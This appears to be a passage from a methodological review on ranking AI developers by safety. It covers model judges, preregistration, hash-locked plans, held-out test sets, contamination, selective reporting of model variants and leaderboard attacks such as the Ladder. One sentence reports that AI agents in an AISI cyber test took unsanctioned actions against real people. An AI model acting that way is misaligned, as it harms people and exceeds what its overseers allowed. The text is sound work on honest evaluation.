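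Only 449 of 1,588 calls to the judges returned a valid verdict. The rest failed for technical reasons, and the failures came in bursts. The valid verdicts covered 375 responses, 301 of which had one judge instead of two. Eslamimehr did not estimate missing scores, so Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which had no scored responses for chemical and biological risk, received no overall score.

The judges scored responses in random order, which limited the effect of the failures. If they had scored one developer at a time, a burst of failures could have removed most of one company's results. Every model had between 38% and 58% of its responses scored. But responses that are missing for technical reasons can still differ from the rest, for example if long answers fail more often. The remaining sample was also small. No difference between the Claude or Gemini models and GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 was significant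 after Holm's correction.

Because no judge scores models from its own developer, different developers are scored by different pairs of judges. Claude's answers go to judges from OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI's answers go to judges from Anthropic and Google. If one judge is stricter than the others, it puts every developer except its own at a disadvantage. The four Claude and Gemini models with complete scores had no harmful compliance, and the four OpenAI models had between 1.2% and 3.3%. A difference that small could come from the models or from the mix of judges. It would be better to have all three judges score every response and to publish the ranking that each judge produces, with and without its own developer's models.

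The study involved no human scoring. In Eslamimehr's plan for a larger one, experts would review the severe cases, the cases where model judges disagree, the successful tool tasks and a sample of responses the judges considered harmless. The experts would rate whether the information is correct, complete and usable, which a model can easily misjudge when the tone is convincing.

### Comparing models without any labels

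Sometimes there are no expert labels because nobody has made a benchmark for the language or sector. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency that must choose between two models. One AI model (the auditor) plays the user, the candidate responds, and another model judges the conversation. Instead of agreement with experts, they require three things of this setup.

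The scores must differ between models whose safety is known to differ. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. A randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored as safer than one of the altered copy at least 89% of the time, and usually close to 100%. The tested model must also affect the scores more than the auditor and the judge do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tested model's influence on the score was 0.52, the auditor's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. Finally, the scores must be stable when the test is repeated.

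The first requirement is easy to meet, since a model without refusals differs from its original far more than two careful developers' models differ from each other. The evidence for the third requirement is weaker than it looks. For the ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. But those nine runs were among the ten, so the two averages would be close in any case. A standard deviation of about 11 points between runs would produce both figures, and the average of ten new runs would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

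Their Norwegian case study used 36 scenarios instead of eight and had less noise. The Norwegian model Borealis scored 6 to 14 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 at three of four sizes. The spread between runs was about 5 points at the two sizes for which they report it. Ten runs are enough to separate the two models on those scenarios. But Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma in the language category at three of the four sizes.

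Gautam and colleagues also measured how often small judges overlook serious failures. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a harmless rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as severe. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so in about 10% of cases, and GPT-5 itself did so in 4% when it rated the cases again. Because GPT-5's ratings are the reference, these figures leave out any failures that GPT-5 also overlooked. Gautam and colleagues state that their method supports only comparisons under one fixed setup, and that experts still have to decide whether the scenarios and the rubric capture what safety means for the agency.

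### Experts or models

Model judges can score every run, and scoring another thousand costs little, while experts in virology or cyber security are scarce and expensive. Reading violent or abusive material for weeks can also harm human scorers.

Expert and model judges both drift over time. Experts get tired or change how they interpret the rubric, and a developer can update a model judge without notice. Drift is easier to catch in a model, because the tester can have it score the same expert-labelled transcripts every month and check whether its sensitivity or specificity has changed. The tester can also use those transcripts to check a replacement judge without paying for new labels.

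A model judge may prefer answers from its own family, a bias that both Eslamimehr and Gautam and colleagues list among the known problems. This doesn't always happen. One of Fiedler's two judges was a newer Gemma model, and it also underrated Gemma 3 in biology. Judges may also share preferences about style. When Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate the quality of answers, rewriting an answer in a fearful tone lowered its score by 0.4 points out of 10 with one judge and 2.0 with another. A developer whose models write in a style that the judge marks down would lose points for reasons unrelated to safety.

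Experts may disagree about what counts as harm. A chemist can determine whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, but whether a joke about a religion is hateful, or advice on evading a protest ban is dangerous, depends on values. Disagreement among people also limits how often a model judge can match their choices. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice between two chatbots' answers 68% of the time, and no judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or that some rule settles their disputes, and the corrections require such a rule when experts disagree.

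For the first kind of question, the sensible design is to have a model judge score every run, have experts label a random sample of each developer's runs, and combine the two sets of scores with PPI++. Experts should also read every run that the judge marks as a severe failure.

When experts disagree about whether a run is unsafe, the rule for settling disagreements can decide how the models rank. Suppose two experts agree that 6% of model X's runs are unsafe, and only one of them considers another 6% unsafe. For model Y, the figures are 8% and 1%. X is safer (6% against 8%) if a run counts as unsafe only when both experts say so, but Y is safer (9% against 12%) if one expert is enough. The tester should publish both results.

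## Preregistering a comparison

A rule for settling disagreements between experts is one of many choices that can decide a ranking. Suppose testers have run models X and Y on the same harmful requests with two system prompts and had two judges score the answers. They could define a refusal as any answer that declines the request, any answer that declines and gives no useful details, or any answer that would be of no practical use. They could report results for either system prompt and from either judge, drop empty answers or count them as safe, and average over all runs or over risk areas. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 defensible analyses, any of which the testers could publish.

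If X and Y are equally safe, at least one of 48 independent analyses would show a significant difference 91% of the time. The 48 analyses here share most of their data, so they aren't independent. If the correlation between any two of them were 0.8, the chance would be about 30%. Testers who hoped X would win could then find a significant result in X's favour about 15% of the time, compared with 2.5% if they had chosen one analysis beforehand. Readers who see one result and don't know about the other 47 can't correct for them.

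Testers can bias a comparison without meaning to, by rechecking the judge and the exclusions only when a result looks wrong to them.

Preregistration prevents testers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. They write down their hypotheses, tests and analysis before the results exist, and file the document with a service that records the date and doesn't allow later changes. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes how the practice spread from medicine, where the American register of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now lists more than half a million studies. Psychologists took it up after a project published in 2015 repeated earlier experiments and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the original studies. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects, and more often report no effect. Vaccaro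 takes this as early evidence that preregistration works, although researchers who preregister may also differ from others in the questions they choose.

### Code, thresholds and exploration

Publishing an evaluation's code doesn't replace preregistration. Anyone can use the code to check that the analysis gives the published number, but not whether the testers tried other analyses first. Vaccaro uses "reproducibility" for being able to reproduce the number and "credibility" for the absence of a hidden search. Published code also leaves reviewers, who have little time, to find out whether another setting would have changed the result.

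Companies' safety policies also set thresholds before the results exist. For example, a developer may promise extra protection once a model reaches a certain level of cyber capability. But this promise commits the company to a response, and can leave it free to choose the test, the harness and the number of attempts after seeing how the model performs. Filing the exact test with the threshold would close that gap.

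Preregistration allows researchers to search their results for patterns that nobody predicted, but they have to label this work as exploratory. A pattern found in a dataset will nearly always look convincing in that same data, so it needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

### The choices to fix

Vaccaro lists 31 kinds of choices in seven groups, from the model version and the token limit to retries, parsing rules and outliers. The list is for behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants, for example in economic games. Experiments on people also allow many choices, but each extra version takes weeks and money. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are already set. Experiments with agents are cheap to rerun and allow many choices, as do safety comparisons that involve harnesses, simulated users and model judges.

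To show how much design choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to move an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The measured effect ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0, compared with a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for people. Depending on the version chosen, a researcher could have reported that models resemble people, that they are immune to anchoring, or that they move away from the anchor.

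This range probably exaggerates how much a careful researcher could change the result by choosing among versions. Each version is one model answering one question, so some of the range may reflect real differences between models and between questions. Averaging over all nine models and five questions would leave 54 versions, whose results would presumably be much closer together. Vaccaro presents the simulation only as an illustration.

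A registration for comparing two developers has to cover the whole path from choosing the models to wording the conclusion. Here is a sketch for an imaginary test of agents from developers X and Y:

| Item | What the testers commit to |
| --- | --- |
| Models and versions | The exact identifiers of X's and Y's flagship models, with the settings that customers get by default |
| Dates | All runs within five days, alternating between the models; if either version changes, both models start again |
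| Scenarios | 1,200 harmful tasks and 300 harmless ones, drawn at random from two longer lists |
| Harness | One independent harness at a named version, with the full system prompt attached |
| Runs | Two per scenario and model, 6,000 in total |
| Exclusions | One rerun after a technical failure, then exclusion; refusals count as safe; no ranking if either model loses more than 5% of its runs |
| Judge | An automatic check, with its code attached, of whether the forbidden action took place; two experts read 200 random runs to look for errors |
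| Primary outcome | The share of runs on harmful tasks in which the agent completed the forbidden action, averaged over scenarios |
| Test | A 95% confidence interval for X's rate minus Y's, paired by scenario |
| Equivalence margin | 1.5 percentage points |
| Conclusion | "X is safer on this test" if the 95% interval lies below zero, and the reverse if it lies above; "no difference larger than 1.5 points" if the 90% interval lies inside the margin; otherwise "this test can't rank X and Y" |

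The testers publish refusals of harmless tasks as a secondary outcome but don't use them for the ranking. Fixing the wording of the conclusions in advance matters because "no significant difference" in a results table can easily become "equally safe" in a press release.

Writing such a plan also lets testers check whether the test is precise enough to answer the question. If both models fail in about 3% of runs and their scenario scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is at most about half a percentage point. Two equally safe models would then pass the equivalence test about 84% of the time, but only 30% of the time with a margin of 1 point. Testers who learn this before running the test can add scenarios, rather than being tempted to widen the margin afterwards.

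Vaccaro would add a record of the pilot work, including how many prompts the testers tried and on which models. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but may have picked the one that gave the expected result. The registration should include the prompts word for word.

### How a hash dates a secret plan

Publishing a plan before the test can reveal too much to the developers, such as the test scenarios. A cryptographic hash lets testers prove that the plan existed without showing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The testers publish the string before the test and the plan afterwards. Anyone can then compute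 the plan's hash and check that it matches the published string.

Hashing alone may not hide a short secret, such as the seed from which a computer generates all the random choices in many tests. Someone could hash every likely seed until one matched the published hash. Testers prevent this by attaching a long random text, called a salt, to the seed before hashing it.

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) used hashes to lock a whole experiment. In this benchmark, AI agents run a simulated greenhouse for a year. It doesn't measure safety, but the procedure would suit a safety test equally well. The software would not start unless the hashes of 167 files and six prompts matched a list made beforehand. The lock also covered the identities of the models and their providers. Ding and Feng published salted hashes of the seeds that generate the 48 test sites but keep the seeds secret, so that nobody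 can prepare for those sites. They locked the analysis code while the experiment was running, before any score existed.

The lock left out the preregistration documents. Ding and Feng recorded the hashes of these documents afterwards, from the version of their code repository that they had uploaded before the run, so readers have to trust the repository's dates. A timestamp from a registration service with no stake in the result would be better evidence.

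After the first part of the experiment, Ding and Feng found a programming error that had given inputs in the wrong order to a forecasting tool and to the numerical optimiser used as a baseline. They made a new lock with the same prompts, reran all 192 baseline campaigns and the affected parts of 26 agent campaigns, and published both sets of results. The table gives each model's average score minus the baseline's, in euros per square metre, with p-values corrected by Holm's method.

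| Model | Original run | Corrected run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −3.09 (p < 0.001) | −5.60 (p < 0.001) |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | −2.05 (p = 0.044) | −4.71 (p < 0.001) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −1.43 (p = 0.29) | −3.99 (p < 0.001) |

The correction made GLM's deficit significant, mainly because the baseline improved. The corrected results are more credible, since the error was real and Ding and Feng kept the seeds, prompts and analysis the same. But they made the correction after seeing the original results, and people search harder for errors in results that disappoint them. The lock couldn't prevent that, but it did ensure that readers can see what changed and how much it mattered.

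A hash also doesn't prove that the tester made only one plan. Someone could publish the hashes of 48 plans and later reveal only the one that worked. The service that stores the hashes should therefore show how many each tester has filed, and for what.

### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general procedure for AI evaluations with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The testers register the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. If outsiders comment on the plan before testing starts, it becomes risky for testers to secretly run the study before registering it, because they may have to change the plan after they have already collected the data.

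Carro and colleagues also criticise the largest developers' system cards for giving little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. A developer that registered its list of benchmarks before testing could not quietly drop bad results.

Others, including McCaslin and colleagues for chemical and biological tests, had recommended preregistering AI evaluations, and AISI stated in 2024 that it uses preregistration to work faster without lowering quality. According to Carro and colleagues, these recommendations gave few details on how to preregister.

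PREP-Eval is probably too permissive for ranking developers. Testers run pilot tests after registration and may adjust the procedure in response. They may also adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data, as long as they document all changes. That is sensible for a company choosing a customer-service bot, but in a close contest between two developers, an adjustment after a first look at the data could decide the winner. The main analysis should therefore stay as registered. Carro and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on six cases, but five are existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the form can accommodate different evaluations, but not that it prevents selective reporting.

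### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Registration works best when the data can't exist yet. A released model is always available, so a tester can run the whole comparison, choose the best analysis and register it the next day. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this:

1. The researchers finish their procedure on current models.
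2. They register it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. They run the registered analysis on the first such model.

Thomas and colleagues address p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until it gives a significant result. They studied researchers who use language models to label data, and chose two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, and none should have been. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of the two days had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the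 reviews as AI-generated, or to pick the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

The hack did not reproduce on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, about 73% in each. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

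These results may reflect chance more than differences between models. A model that guessed at random would label at least 53 of 100 second days as lower about 31% of the time. In the published results for the diaries, 44 of 184 combinations of model and configuration, or 24%, reached that threshold. Configurations that reached it on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time. Success on one model therefore hardly predicted success on the next, as you would expect if most of the hacks were luck. Any fresh test, such as new diaries with the same model, might have stopped about as many hacks as testing on the next model did. For the reviews, the repeat rate was 26% against an overall rate of 12%, so some configurations probably had a real effect that carried over between models.

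To compare developers, testers would register their analysis now and apply it to each developer's next flagship model. Because those models don't exist yet, nobody can try the analysis on them beforehand. Collecting new data on existing models wouldn't rule this out. The rule for what counts as a flagship must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues excluded mini, lite and special-purpose versions, and they suggest conditions such as a price range or a minimum benchmark score. They also recommend deciding in advance what to do if a company starts a new family of models.

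The disadvantage is that testers must wait for new models. With four companies' models eligible, the median wait was 10.3 days and the mean 14.5. Testers who compare two particular developers must wait for both to release a model. Among the models that Thomas and colleagues list, Anthropic's releases were 13 to 72 days apart and OpenAI's 2 to 98. The method also suits regular rankings better than urgent decisions about a model that is already in use.

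### Draft guidance and proposals for audits

Official guidance doesn't yet specify what testers must register. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2, the voluntary guidance on which the Princeton researchers commented. The draft's three sections cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it recommends that evaluators state what they are measuring and how they will use the results, justify each benchmark, and design the test so that models are comparable. Testers who follow these steps in order will have written most of a registration, but they could still change the plan unnoticed if it has no independent date. NIST's own summary of the draft doesn't mention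 filing a registration.

Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. In July, a guide from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, still linked to the draft. The guide leaves out adversarial testing, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, where a ranking of developers depends most on testers' choices. In August, NIST opened another evaluation document, AI 200-2, for comment.

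*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Auditors would follow a standard process, define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of accepting the company's, and protect those criteria against gaming. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

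Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose methods and change the scope as problems emerge. That is right for an investigation, since an auditor who finds a hidden fault shouldn't ignore it to follow a plan. But if one developer's audit expands and another's doesn't, the number of problems found in each no longer shows which developer is safer. Registering a core of identical tests, and letting auditors investigate freely alongside it, would allow both a fair comparison and a flexible investigation.

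### Objections

The easiest way to cheat on preregistration is to look at results first, because each run is so cheap. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who used language models as simulated participants in economic experiments. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because high costs used to limit the search for a convenient result. The proposed template asks researchers to declare their pilot work and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. A researcher can still lie on the form, but that is riskier than keeping quiet about earlier runs.

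An auditor could also compare a tester's bills with the number of runs it reported. Ding and Feng similarly audited all 21,134 model calls in their experiment and confirmed that the amount they were charged matched the calls on record. Comparing bills would not catch a tester with a second account, or a developer that tests its own models without paying for them. In those cases, it is safer to wait for the next model or use scenarios the tester hasn't seen.

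A tester can also register many plans and publish only the one that succeeds. According to Thomas and colleagues, the registration service AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a fixed period.

Preregistration can still work when models change quickly, although some worry that it can't. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold. A registration that lists exact model versions and dates makes it easy to tell when findings have expired. Registering the next test needn't delay it much, because testers can reuse most of the document and change only the models and dates. They should still keep every input and output, in case a provider updates a model without announcing it.

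Plans also fail when applied to real data, as Gringras found, and as Ding and Feng did. Testers can prepare for some of these failures with a staged registration, which specifies in advance how early results will change the plan. In Vaccaro's example, researchers lengthen the context if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and switch to harder items if it exceeds 90%. In a safety test, testers could commit to using a second, stronger set of attacks if neither model fails in the first 200 runs. If they change the plan for a reason they didn't foresee, they should publish the results of both the original and changed plans, unless the original result is impossible to compute. If the two results favor different developers, the safety ranking isn't settled.

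Registering only one analysis out of 48 is arbitrary, but testers can register all 48 with a rule for combining them. They might commit to calling X safer only if its unsafe rate is significantly lower in the main analysis and lower in every other one. Comparisons will end without a winner more often than under a single analysis, but the winner, when there is one, won't depend on how testers defined a refusal.

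The worry that preregistration discourages unexpected findings is more serious in safety research than in most fields, because an unexpected failure may be the most important finding. A registration wouldn't have stopped AISI from reporting at once that agents in its cyber test had acted against real people, and it shouldn't delay action against a dangerous model. But the count of 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol would be an exploratory result. To compare the models, AISI could register a second test that defines an unsanctioned action and gives each model the same number of runs.

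## Locked test sets that developers cannot see

Even when preregistration keeps testers from adapting their analysis to the results, developers can still adapt their models to the test. Scores on a public benchmark can become misleading in three ways. The scenarios can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers can train on similar scenarios, such as paraphrases or new prompts in the same style. They can also make many versions of a model and publish the one with the best score.

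### Training on the test

Contamination is often accidental. According to MLCommons (2026), a non-profit consortium that produces benchmarks, even companies with rules against training on test data struggle to keep it out of their enormous training sets. Suppose model X has a true unsafe rate of 5%, but its training data included 60% of a benchmark's scenarios with safe answers, so it never fails on those. It fails on 5% of the other 40%, so its measured unsafe rate is 0.4 × 5% = 2%. Model Y, with a true rate of 4% and no contamination, scores 4% and ranks below X even though it is safer.

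Some test publishers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that reveals whether a file was in the training data. This doesn't help if developers train on variations of the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), warns that developers can use published scenarios to generate new training data.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such training can help. They trained a model on instruction data with different shares of conversations from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, but brought little benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard doesn't measure safety, but a safety benchmark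 with a recognisable style probably has the same weakness.

Training on data similar to the test can be legitimate. Teaching a model to refuse thousands of new harmful requests makes it safer against requests of that kind. The score is misleading only if the improvement doesn't carry over to requests in other styles.

### Picking the best of many versions

Selection distorts a ranking even if no scenario ever reaches the training data. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions that all have an unsafe rate of 10%, and each score has an independent chance error of 1.5 points, as it would with 400 independent scenarios per version. The lowest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

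1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points.

The chosen version therefore appears to fail 7.2% of the time, but its expected failure rate on 400 fresh scenarios is still 10%.

| Equally safe versions tested | Apparent improvement of the best one, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 3.4 |

The gain from picking the best-scoring version is smaller if all versions face the same scenarios, because an unusually easy set helps them all equally. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gain from 20 versions halves to 1.4 points. Picking the best score can also find a better model. If the versions' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and their errors are independent, the best of 20 scores is about 3.4 points below the average. About 1 point of that is real and the rest is luck.

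Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic labs tested none. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Eight of the paper's 13 researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

To measure how much a developer can gain by publishing only its best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. Arena also argued that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows. This doesn't remove the bias, because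 developers that submit more variants still gain more from luck.

The size of the effect is disputed. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 rating points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These can't both be right for the same simulation, since more variants should bring a larger gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal, simulated 50 identical variants, found negligible differences, and objects that the paper's result depends entirely on the assumed variance. By the calculation above, 20 variants give a 50-point gain only if their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. The scores of identical models with thousands of votes each vary less than that, but those of different variants may not. For example, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

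Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants anonymously and receive the results privately. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. This removes the luck in the developer's choice of version if the final score excludes the votes used to make that choice. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

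### The development part and the locked part

A held-out split protects against contamination and selection. The testers divide their scenarios at random into two parts. They use the development part, which developers may see, to adjust the harness and the judge, and they keep the locked part for the final measurement. All variants of one request must go into the same part, because a developer who has seen one phrasing has nearly seen the others.

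If the same people write the development scenarios and the locked scenarios, a model tuned to their style will do well on both. The testers should therefore commission some of the locked scenarios from people who did not work on the development scenarios.

Whoever holds the locked part should neither build the models nor tune the test. ISED considers impartial third parties suitable, including the government bodies in the international measurement network. The holder can publish a hash of the locked file in advance, so that nobody can swap scenarios unnoticed. A sensible rule is to open the locked part once for each released model, record every opening and publish every score.

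Comparing the two parts can also reveal contamination. In the earlier example, X scores 2% on the development part and 5% on the locked part, while Y scores 4% on both. With 1,000 independent scenarios in each part, X's gap of 3 points has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Y's equal scores suggest that the locked part isn't simply harder.

Even a locked test set becomes less reliable as developers submit to it, because every reported score contains some information about it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only these scores. Suppose the locked test set has 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and developers submit guardrails that classify them. A developer submits 100 guardrails that each follow a different arbitrary rule, such as whether the number of letters in the prompt is odd. Each is right about half the time, with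 a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The developer reverses every rule that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined guardrail would score about 60% on the locked test set, or about 79% if the developer had submitted 1,000 guardrails. On new prompts, it would still be right only half the time.

A precise score reveals more than a rough one. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values and can carry at most about 10 bits of information, while a grade on a five-step scale can carry at most about 2.3 bits.

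### Two algorithms for using a locked part repeatedly

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, designed an algorithm that answers many questions about a model without revealing much about the locked part. The testers choose a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and then follow these steps for each version:

1. Calculate the unsafe rate on the development part and on the locked part.
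2. Add a small random number to the threshold.
3. If the gap between the two rates is no larger than the noisy threshold, report the development rate.
4. If the gap is larger, report the locked rate plus a small random number, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

Suppose the threshold is 2 points. A version that scores 4.0% on the development part and 4.6% on the locked part usually gets the answer 4.0%, so the developer learns almost nothing new. A version that has memorised the development part scores 1.0% there and 4.8% on the locked part, so the answer is about 4.8% and the budget shrinks. The noise keeps the developer from working out the verdict on any single scenario. In an experiment on data with no real pattern, repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a useless classifier look much better than guessing, while the algorithm's answers stayed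 close to the truth.

The answers can be wrong by about as much as the threshold, and two careful developers may differ by less than 2 points. The method is therefore useful during model development, but a ranking should use a locked part of the test set that nobody has queried.

The Ladder reports only the best result so far. The testers choose a step size and run every new version on the locked part:

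1. Report the first version's unsafe rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
2. If a later version's rate is lower than the reported best by more than one step, report the new rate, rounded in the same way.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

If the Ladder uses a step of 3 points and the first of the 20 equally safe versions scores 9.6%, the leaderboard shows 9%, and only a score below 6% can change it. The chance that any of the other 19 scores below 6% is about 7%. Without the Ladder, the leaderboard would show the best score, about 7.2% on average.

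Blum and Hardt prove that, for n scenarios and k submissions, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). The number of submissions has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. But with 12,000 scenarios and 1,000 submissions, the expression equals 11 percentage points before multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee is much too loose for comparing careful developers. The Ladder also does not report real improvements smaller than one step. A second version of the algorithm has no fixed step and accepts an improvement only if it exceeds the standard error of the paired difference.

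### Retiring scenarios and linking scores

No algorithm keeps a locked part fresh forever. Testers should retire scenarios that have leaked or no longer distinguish between models. MLCommons plans to decide this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A common version extends NIST's mixed model with a discrimination parameter c for each scenario:

log( x / (1 − x) ) = c × (a + b),

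where x is the chance of failure, a belongs to the model and b to the scenario. If c is close to zero, safe and unsafe models fail equally often on the scenario, so it adds only noise to a ranking. If b is very low, no model fails.

Testers can move scenarios that every current model passes to a separate regression test, because a later model may fail them. Removing these scenarios from the main benchmark raises every model's unsafe rate, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

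The simplest solution is to run all the models again on the new set. When that is too expensive, testers can link the two sets by running a few models on both. Suppose X and Y faced both sets, while Z, a newer model, faced only the new one:

| Model | Old set | New set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 4% | 9% |
| Y | 6% | 13% |
| Z | about 3.6% (linked) | 8% |

The log-odds, log(x / (1 − x)), rise by 0.86 for X and 0.85 for Y from the old set to the new one. Subtracting the average rise from Z's log-odds on the new set gives an estimate of about 3.6% for Z on the old set. With 1,000 independent scenarios in each set, chance error in the link alone leaves a range of about 2.8% to 4.5%. This error affects every model that testers link this way.

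Linking also assumes that X and Y haven't changed and that neither has trained on the old set. If both have trained on it, the new set looks harder than it is, and Z gets a linked score that is too good. The linking models must also still be available. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

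### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme with locked data, in July 2026. According to NIST's road map (2026), data providers submit datasets that nobody else can see, and developers submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST plans four phases, eventually growing to hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of testing.

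NIST posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. Developers can still submit 20 versions, but readers can count them, which they couldn't do for Meta's private variants.

AITE can't yet help rank developers by safety. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three image tasks: reading measurements from quantum devices (641 trials), checking variants in human genomes (10,000), and recognising emergencies in pictures (3,000). The third concerns public safety, but it doesn't test whether the model itself behaves safely. The only model on the page is an unnamed example. NIST's *FAQs* also warn that results on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. AITE may become useful for safety later, because NIST wants it to hold sensitive government data, and a system secure enough for that might also hold test scenarios too dangerous to publish.

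### AILuminate

AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots, uses hidden prompts to compare developers. *AILuminate* (2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts drawn at random from one pool. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other for official grades. Both sets have 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

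Sets of this size make it easy to detect overfitting to the practice prompts. If a model's unsafe rate is about 2% and the prompts are independent, the difference between its practice and official unsafe rates has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, so memorisation that lowered the practice rate by half a point would be detectable. But the two sets come from the same three suppliers, so the comparison can't detect tuning to the suppliers' style.

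MLCommons therefore bars developers from analysing the hazard topics and training a model to refuse questions about them. It also requires the system they advertise to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one it tested. A developer who breaks these rules, even by accident, risks a permanent ban.

Models receive one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Four depend on how often the model fails relative to a reference system, and Excellent requires an unsafe rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 12,000 prompts produce about 12 failures, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.17%. Grades give developers little information about the test set, but two models with the same grade can have failure rates that differ by a factor of three.

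MLCommons now publishes results in English and French, and has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks. A good score on hidden prompts doesn't guarantee that a model is safe under attack, because the main benchmark has only simple requests and basic tricks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received Good or Very Good grades, but safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks.

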